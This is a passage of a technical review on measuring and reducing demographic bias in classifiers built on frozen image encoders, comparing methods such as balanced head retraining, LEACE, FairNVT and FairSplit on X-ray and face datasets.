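For a classifier on frozen chest X-ray features, this difference was 0.225 when the two groups were X-rays taken from different directions. Hospitals often take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand, so some of the difference may come from more severe disease in those patients. Film rotation gave a difference of 0.046. Filling in the black corners that rotation leaves on the image didn't reduce it, so the classifier evidently wasn't using them. The same comparison would work for sex or race, given labels for the groups.

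### Should encoders contain demographic information at all?

A team led by Google researchers argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that developers should not try to strip sensitive information from general-purpose embeddings. In *An intentional approach to managing bias in general purpose embedding models* (Weng, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024), they say that the embeddings should ideally contain as much information as the original data. Removing sensitive attributes could make later classifiers less accurate and give a false impression of neutrality while leaving them biased. They recommend auditing each finished classifier instead, on patients who represent everyone it will be used for. (Google distributes such encoders itself, so this advice puts most of the work on its users.)

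The Boston results support their position, since removing race didn't narrow the race gap and a small neural network could still recover race. Petersen and colleagues add a theoretical reason. If an embedding contains no information about the group, any head trained on it must flag the same share of patients in every group. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 20%, even if the original images would allow a perfect diagnosis.

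But the recommendation assumes that someone can do the audit. Of the six chest X-ray datasets in the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. A hospital without group labels can't measure a subgroup gap, residualise the embeddings or run a shortcut test. Being unable to inspect the encoder is less of an obstacle, because a hospital that gets only embeddings from an interface can still test its own classifier if it has group labels.

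An audit by the encoder's provider is a poor substitute for testing the classifier on the data where it will be used. Yang and colleagues found that, in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks with smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on other datasets.

A hospital could also estimate the missing labels. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* found that correcting bias with reasonably accurate guesses worked better than not correcting it, both in simulations and on social media data. But random errors in the guesses make gaps between groups look smaller. If 10% of the patients in each of two equally large groups get the wrong label at random, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 8. Inferring race from an X-ray also raises privacy concerns, and race would be harder to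 infer from an embedding stripped of that information.

If a hospital can't audit its classifier, an encoder with demographic information removed might reduce the gaps between age groups, but there is little evidence that it would reduce those between racial groups. The 2024 networks that encoded the least demographic information and were fairest in new settings had all their weights trained for one diagnosis, so they don't show what would happen if a provider removed the same information from an embedding meant for many tasks. Even for age, the removal had side effects. With BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 had a lower underdiagnosis rate than those aged 60 to 80 before the removal, and a higher one afterward.

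## Can demographic bias be reduced while the encoder stays frozen?

Demographic bias can often be reduced a good deal without changing the encoder's weights. Retraining the head on group-balanced data is the simplest method and works well if the embedding contains enough information about the task. Methods that remove group information from the embedding can also narrow gaps between groups, but removing all of it can make a classifier less accurate and sometimes less fair.

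### Retraining the head on balanced data

A head trained on biased data gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, including shortcuts. In CelebA, most blond people are women, so a head trained to detect blond hair also learns to use features that indicate gender. If the training data had the same proportion of blond people among men and women, gender would no longer help predict hair colour, and a new head would gain little from using it.

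Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network on biased data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on data balanced by group, where a group is a combination of class and attribute, such as blond men. Their encoder had been trained on the task, so its features suited the task better than those of an off-the-shelf encoder might.

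*Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks* (Basu, Mallick and Babu, 2024) tried balancing with off-the-shelf frozen encoders on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The table shows accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Training data for the head | ResNet-18 | ViT-H |
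|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 88.0% |
| No birds on the unusual background | 18.2% | 80.1% |
| Balanced by group | 83.6% | 92.4% |

Balancing more than doubled ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on this task, while the larger ViT-H encoder hardly needed it. But an encoder's resistance to one bias may not extend to others, since ViT-H's worst-group accuracy on blond hair in CelebA was only 6.7%. In the yellow-square experiments, balancing removed only part of the planted bias when the encoder was frozen.

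Basu and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-18 to recognise gender, then trained a classifier for blond hair on its features. Worst-group accuracy was 6.5% with biased training data and 43.3% with balanced data. When the encoder was pretrained to recognise smiles instead, worst-group accuracy with biased data was 46.3%. Average accuracy across the groups was only 53% to 58%, barely better than guessing, so these tests are weak evidence on whether the encoder or the data matters more.

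Balancing and GroupDRO both require a group label for every training image. GroupDRO improved breast-density predictions on mammograms by giving more weight to the worst-performing dataset. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reduced the need for group labels by choosing retraining examples on which models disagreed.

### Finding the bias without group labels

Basu and colleagues propose a method that requires no group labels for training. It places a small adapter, with one hidden layer, between the frozen encoder and a linear head, and has three steps:

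1. Train the adapter and head with unusually strong weight decay. This makes the classifier rely even more on the shortcut, so it does badly on blond men but still does well on blond women.
2. Sort the training images into clusters according to the adapter's features. Because these features exaggerate the bias, the clusters should roughly separate men from women.
3. Train a new adapter and head with a loss that makes the rare class in each cluster count for more.

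The loss compares directions. If θₖ is the angle between an image's features and the head's weights for class k, the score for that class is

s × cos(θₖ + mₖ)

where s is a fixed scale and mₖ is a margin, equal to 1 minus the class's share of the image's cluster. Suppose a cluster is 95% non-blond and 5% blond. The margins, in radians, are 0.05 for "not blond" and 0.95 for "blond".

Suppose an image from this cluster has features at 60° to both sets of weights, so that without margins each class would have a probability of 50%. With s = 8, the margins change the scores to 3.6 for "not blond" and −3.3 for "blond". The loss is then about 7 if the person is blond and about 0.001 if not. Training therefore concentrates on the blond people in this cluster until their features point clearly towards the "blond" class. The method also adds random noise to the margins, because some images end up in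 the wrong cluster.

The table compares worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and after training with the margin loss.

| Frozen encoder | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: margin loss | Blond hair: ordinary | Blond hair: margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 38.9% | 80.3% | 27.2% | 81.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 79.3% | 36.1% | 90.5% |
| ViT-B | 59.7% | 74.9% | 31.7% | 87.3% |

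With ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the method came within about three points of balancing by group. Contrastive Adapter, an earlier method for frozen encoders, did slightly better with CLIP on Waterbirds (82.0%) and about the same with CLIP on blond hair, but worse in the other four comparisons. Several other methods, mostly designed for trainable encoders, gave inconsistent results. LfF, for example, raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 66.1% but lowered it on blond hair to 13.3%.

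Adapting the margins to the clusters was essential. With a margin of 0.5 for every class, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-18 was 55.8% on Waterbirds and 34.4% on blond hair. The first step mattered less, since clustering the original embeddings instead of the adapter's features still gave worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and 80.5%.

The method requires every group to appear in the training data and the shortcut to be strong enough in the embedding for the first step to exaggerate it. Basu and colleagues also used a small validation set balanced by group to choose the settings. The method doesn't use the group labels of these images, but someone has to know the groups to balance the set.

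### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, and many methods aim for one of two other definitions of fairness. Demographic parity means the classifier flags the same share of people in each group. Equalised odds means it has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in each group.

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when a disease is more common in one group. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity because it predicts the disease more often in that group.

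More generally, if π is the share of a group that is sick, the classifier flags a share of

π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Under equalised odds, a classifier has the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The difference between the shares of two groups that it flags, called the demographic-parity gap, is then the difference in prevalence multiplied by Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are sick and J is 0.6, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points.

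Papers calculate the equalised-odds gap differently. *FairNVT*, discussed below, averages the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates, while *FairSplit* adds them, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### Erasing a group from the embedding

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, introduced a way to remove all linear information about a group from an embedding while changing the embedding as little as possible. For an embedding x with average μ, it computes

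x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance. P projects the result onto the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. After the subtraction, both groups have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess.

For example, suppose two features are already uncorrelated with equal variance. Women average (0.6, 0.8) and men (−0.6, −0.8), and the overall average is zero. The embedding (1, 0.5) has a component of (0.6, 0.8) along the line between the two averages. LEACE subtracts that component, leaving (0.4, −0.3), and applies the same formula to everyone. The residualisation used with the Boston X-rays instead subtracts a value that depends on the patient's group, so a hospital would need to know the group of every new patient.

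Nonlinear information about a demographic attribute can survive erasure with LEACE. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to features for detecting fluid in the lungs on CheXpert X-rays. The best of several linear and nonlinear probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.96 both before and after erasure. The result comes from a single training run, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show that LEACE fails in general.

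Giving two groups the same average embedding also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A linear head's average score will be the same for both groups, but if one group's scores are more spread out, different shares of the two groups can fall above the cut-off.

### Adding noise to group information

In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the group information and then obscure it with noise. They attach two sets of adapters to the layers of a frozen vision transformer. One set learns the task and produces a task embedding, while the other learns to predict the group and produces a sensitive embedding. An extra loss penalizes overlap between the two embeddings.

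The method limits the length of the sensitive embedding, adds random noise to it and joins it to the task embedding. The head uses the combined embedding. Training also includes a fairness loss, the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. The method doesn't need group labels for new images, but its adapters sit inside the encoder, so a hospital couldn't use it on stored embeddings.

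The table compares an ordinary adapter and head with FairNVT on CelebA. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Task (group) | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: FairNVT | Parity gap: ordinary | Parity gap: FairNVT | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: FairNVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (gender) | 89.6% | 93.1% | 16.4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Big nose (age) | 81.2% | 83.4% | 30.8 | 22.9 | 22.0 | 11.1 |
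| Wavy hair (gender) | 84.4% | 87.8% | 37.8 | 30.4 | 27.6 | 17.1 |

Much of the improvement in fairness comes from the fairness loss. With one ordinary adapter and this loss alone, the odds gap was 1.4 points for smiling and 9.9 for big noses, both smaller than with the full method. Accuracy was also lower, by 1.7 points for smiling and 2.7 for big noses, so the second set of adapters and the noise mainly helped the classifier stay accurate.

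For the smiling task, a network trained to recover gender from the combined embedding was only 52.1% accurate, but this understates how much gender information remains despite the noise. A similar network was 68.3% accurate on the task embedding alone, which is part of the combined embedding. A better-trained network could ignore the noisy part and do at least as well.

Repeated access makes gender easier to recover, because averaging k independent noisy copies divides the variance of the noise by k. With 50 copies, gender could be recovered with 92.5% accuracy. The random noise also means that the classifier can give different answers for the same photograph.

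### A fairer embedding for more than one task

*FairSplit* trains an adapter on the encoder's output and divides the adapter's features into two sets. The head uses only the "fair" set. The other set can hold information about the demographic group, so the adapter doesn't have to discard it.

To decide where a feature belongs, the method compares how much the feature varies among people with the same label (V_label) and among people in the same group (V_group). It calculates

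b = V_group / (V_label + V_group)

and puts the feature in the fair set if b is above 0.5. A feature with V_label = 2 and V_group = 6 has b = 0.75. It is fairly constant within each class but varies a lot within each group, so it probably says more about the label than about the group. During training, a further loss reduces the statistical dependence between the fair set and the group, and increases it for the other set.

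The most relevant test measured whether an adapter trained for one task also makes another task fairer. The researchers trained adapters on three frozen encoders to recognise high cheekbones in CelebA, using gender labels. They then kept the adapters fixed and trained a new linear head to predict whether a person was young, without using gender labels. The table shows results for this second task. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, with a maximum of 100.

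| Frozen encoder | Average precision: ordinary | Average precision: FairSplit | Parity gap: ordinary | Parity gap: FairSplit | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 | 93.1 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The demographic-parity gap fell by about half or more with every encoder, while average precision fell by 3 to 4.3 points. This suggests that a team with group labels could train an adapter once and share it with teams that don't have such labels. But both tasks concerned facial appearance and used the same collection of celebrity portraits, so the result may not hold for a different kind of image or an unrelated diagnosis.

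Gender could still be recovered from the fair set. Across four tasks with frozen CLIP, a linear probe did so with 50% to 64% accuracy and a nonlinear probe with 89% to 97%, so a nonlinear head could bring some of the bias back. A separate test used a trainable encoder to predict the label "attractive". The parity gap was 18.3 points with a linear head and 23.1 with a nonlinear one, both far below the gap of about 53 points from ordinary training.

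### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

A developer with access to the encoder can also suppress parts of it without changing any weights. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tried this with attention heads in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. An attention head is a component of a transformer layer that combines information from different parts of the image, and is unrelated to the classifier head. The CLIP encoder they studied has 384 attention heads.

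CLIP's embedding is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other components. Yasser and colleagues compared each head's average contribution with the embeddings of phrases about occupations, such as "physician", and about gender, such as "feminine face". They looked for heads that responded strongly to one gender in particular and were also relevant to occupations. They switched off these heads by replacing each one's contribution with its average over all images.

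The test used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP originally misclassified 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Switching off four attention heads near the end of the encoder lowered the average association between gender and predicted occupation (Cramér's V) from 0.381 to 0.362, a reduction of only 5%. Accuracy rose slightly from 64.3%. Switching off four randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not have the same effect, so the selected heads do seem to carry gender information.

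The small reduction may be overstated, because the researchers chose their selection thresholds using the same measure and photographs they used to calculate it. The effects were weaker and less consistent for age. Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to locate bias, not remove it. They found that switching off an attention head can shift predictions towards another group instead of making them neutral.

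### Why removing all group information can backfire

Parikh and colleagues compare two goals for a fair embedding. Full independence requires the features to have the same distribution in every demographic group, so any head on them satisfies demographic parity. Independence within each class requires this only among people with the same label. For example, the features of sick women must have the same distribution as those of sick men, and the same must hold for healthy women and healthy men. Any head on these features satisfies equalised odds.

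Full independence also forces the errors that Petersen and colleagues described. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Suppose each group has 100 people. If the classifier flags 20 people in each group, it must miss at least 10 sick people in A and wrongly flag at least 10 healthy people in B. If it flags 30 in each, it could be perfect for A but must wrongly flag at least 20 healthy people in B.

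In general, a classifier that flags a share q of a group has an error rate of at least |q − π| there. The minimum for the two groups together is therefore

|q − 0.3| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.2

whatever q is. The errors also violate equalised odds. In the first case, the classifier finds at most two-thirds of the sick people in A but could find all of those in B.

If the demographic-parity gap is only partly removed, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates is lower. It equals the difference in prevalence minus the remaining gap. In CelebA, the shares of men and women labelled "attractive" differ by 40 points. *FairSplit* reduced the parity gap to 18.3 points, so its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 21.7 points.

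To test the theory, Parikh and colleagues removed half the positive examples from the lower-prevalence group in each dataset, which widened the difference in prevalence between the groups. They then reshaped the features to make them nearly independent of group. The table shows results for income in the Adult census data, occupation in Dutch census data, reoffending in the COMPAS data, and two findings on CheXpert X-rays. The groups are defined by race in COMPAS and by sex in the other datasets.

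| Task | AUROC: untreated | AUROC: full | AUROC: within class | Odds gap: untreated | Odds gap: full | Odds gap: within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Occupation (Dutch) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Reoffending | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
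| Enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the Adult data, full independence lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Independence within each class reduced the gap to 0.08 with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

However, the Adult result is fragile. It depends on a cut-off of about 0.2, chosen to maximise Youden's J. At a cut-off of 0.5, the untreated gap was 0.39, and both kinds of independence reduced it to 0.06, partly because the fully independent classifier then labelled few people as high earners. A run-by-run table in the same paper lists gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for independence within each class, not 0.08. Those runs may have used different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

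The Dutch data better support the warning about full independence. Full independence widened the gap from about 0.05 to 0.31 at one cut-off and 0.22 at the other. Even without the artificial change in prevalence, the gap under full independence was 0.27.

On the X-rays, full independence roughly halved the gap. The differences in prevalence were smaller there, about 10 points for fluid in the lungs and 7.5 for an enlarged heart. The untreated classifiers also seem to have exaggerated these differences. If J was about 0.5, a classifier with equalised odds would have had demographic-parity gaps of about 5 and 4 points, but the untreated classifiers' gaps were 14.7 and 13.0. Removing some information about sex could therefore correct the exaggeration.

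This explanation fits the results when full independence was enforced less strongly. The odds gap fell to 0.02 for fluid in the lungs and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, about as low as with independence within each class. Enforcing full independence more strongly widened both gaps to 0.05. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods may have improved fairness because they left in some group information.

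Independence within each class has drawbacks too. For fluid in the lungs, the predicted probabilities had been well calibrated, but they became on average about 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. Independence can also hide real differences between patients. If sick women tended to have milder disease than sick men, matching the two groups would give a mild case in a woman the same features as a more severe case in a man.

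Independence within each class has an advantage over full independence for domain adaptation. If the prevalence in each group changes at a new hospital but sick and healthy patients look the same as before, independence within each class still holds, whereas full independence is lost. When Parikh and colleagues simulated such a change, the equalised-odds gap under independence within each class stayed small (0.05 before and 0.03 after), while the demographic-parity gap under full independence rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

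### Options for users without group labels

LEACE, *FairNVT* and *FairSplit* all need group labels for training, though *FairSplit* can work with some of them missing. With a trainable encoder and the "attractive" label, its parity gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, compared with 18.3 when all were present. But when 30% of the labels were wrong, the method brought no improvement. It may therefore be better to leave uncertain labels blank than to guess them.

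A user with no group labels could try the margin loss of Basu and colleagues, which works with embeddings obtained through an interface. The clustering step takes little compute. On CelebA with ResNet-18, clustering 1% of the images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 81.6% when all were clustered. The main danger is that the clusters may not correspond to demographic groups. In medical images, they could easily separate scanners or hospitals instead, and the correction would then do little for the patients who need it. The method also starts by exaggerating a bias, so if the later steps fail, the classifier could end up less fair than an ordinary one.

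Another option is to use an adapter that someone else has trained with group labels, as in *FairSplit*'s second task. The user would still need to keep the head linear, since a nonlinear head could recover the hidden information.

It is hard to tell whether any of this is necessary or has worked. Basu and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on the training data with accuracy on a group-balanced validation set. On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, the gap was 25 points, which they take as a sign that the classifier had learned the shortcut, but ordinary overfitting produces the same gap. Their more reliable test is to label the groups in a small validation set and check whether the worst group's accuracy drops sharply as weight decay increases. A sharp drop means the embedding contains a shortcut that the margin loss can probably find.
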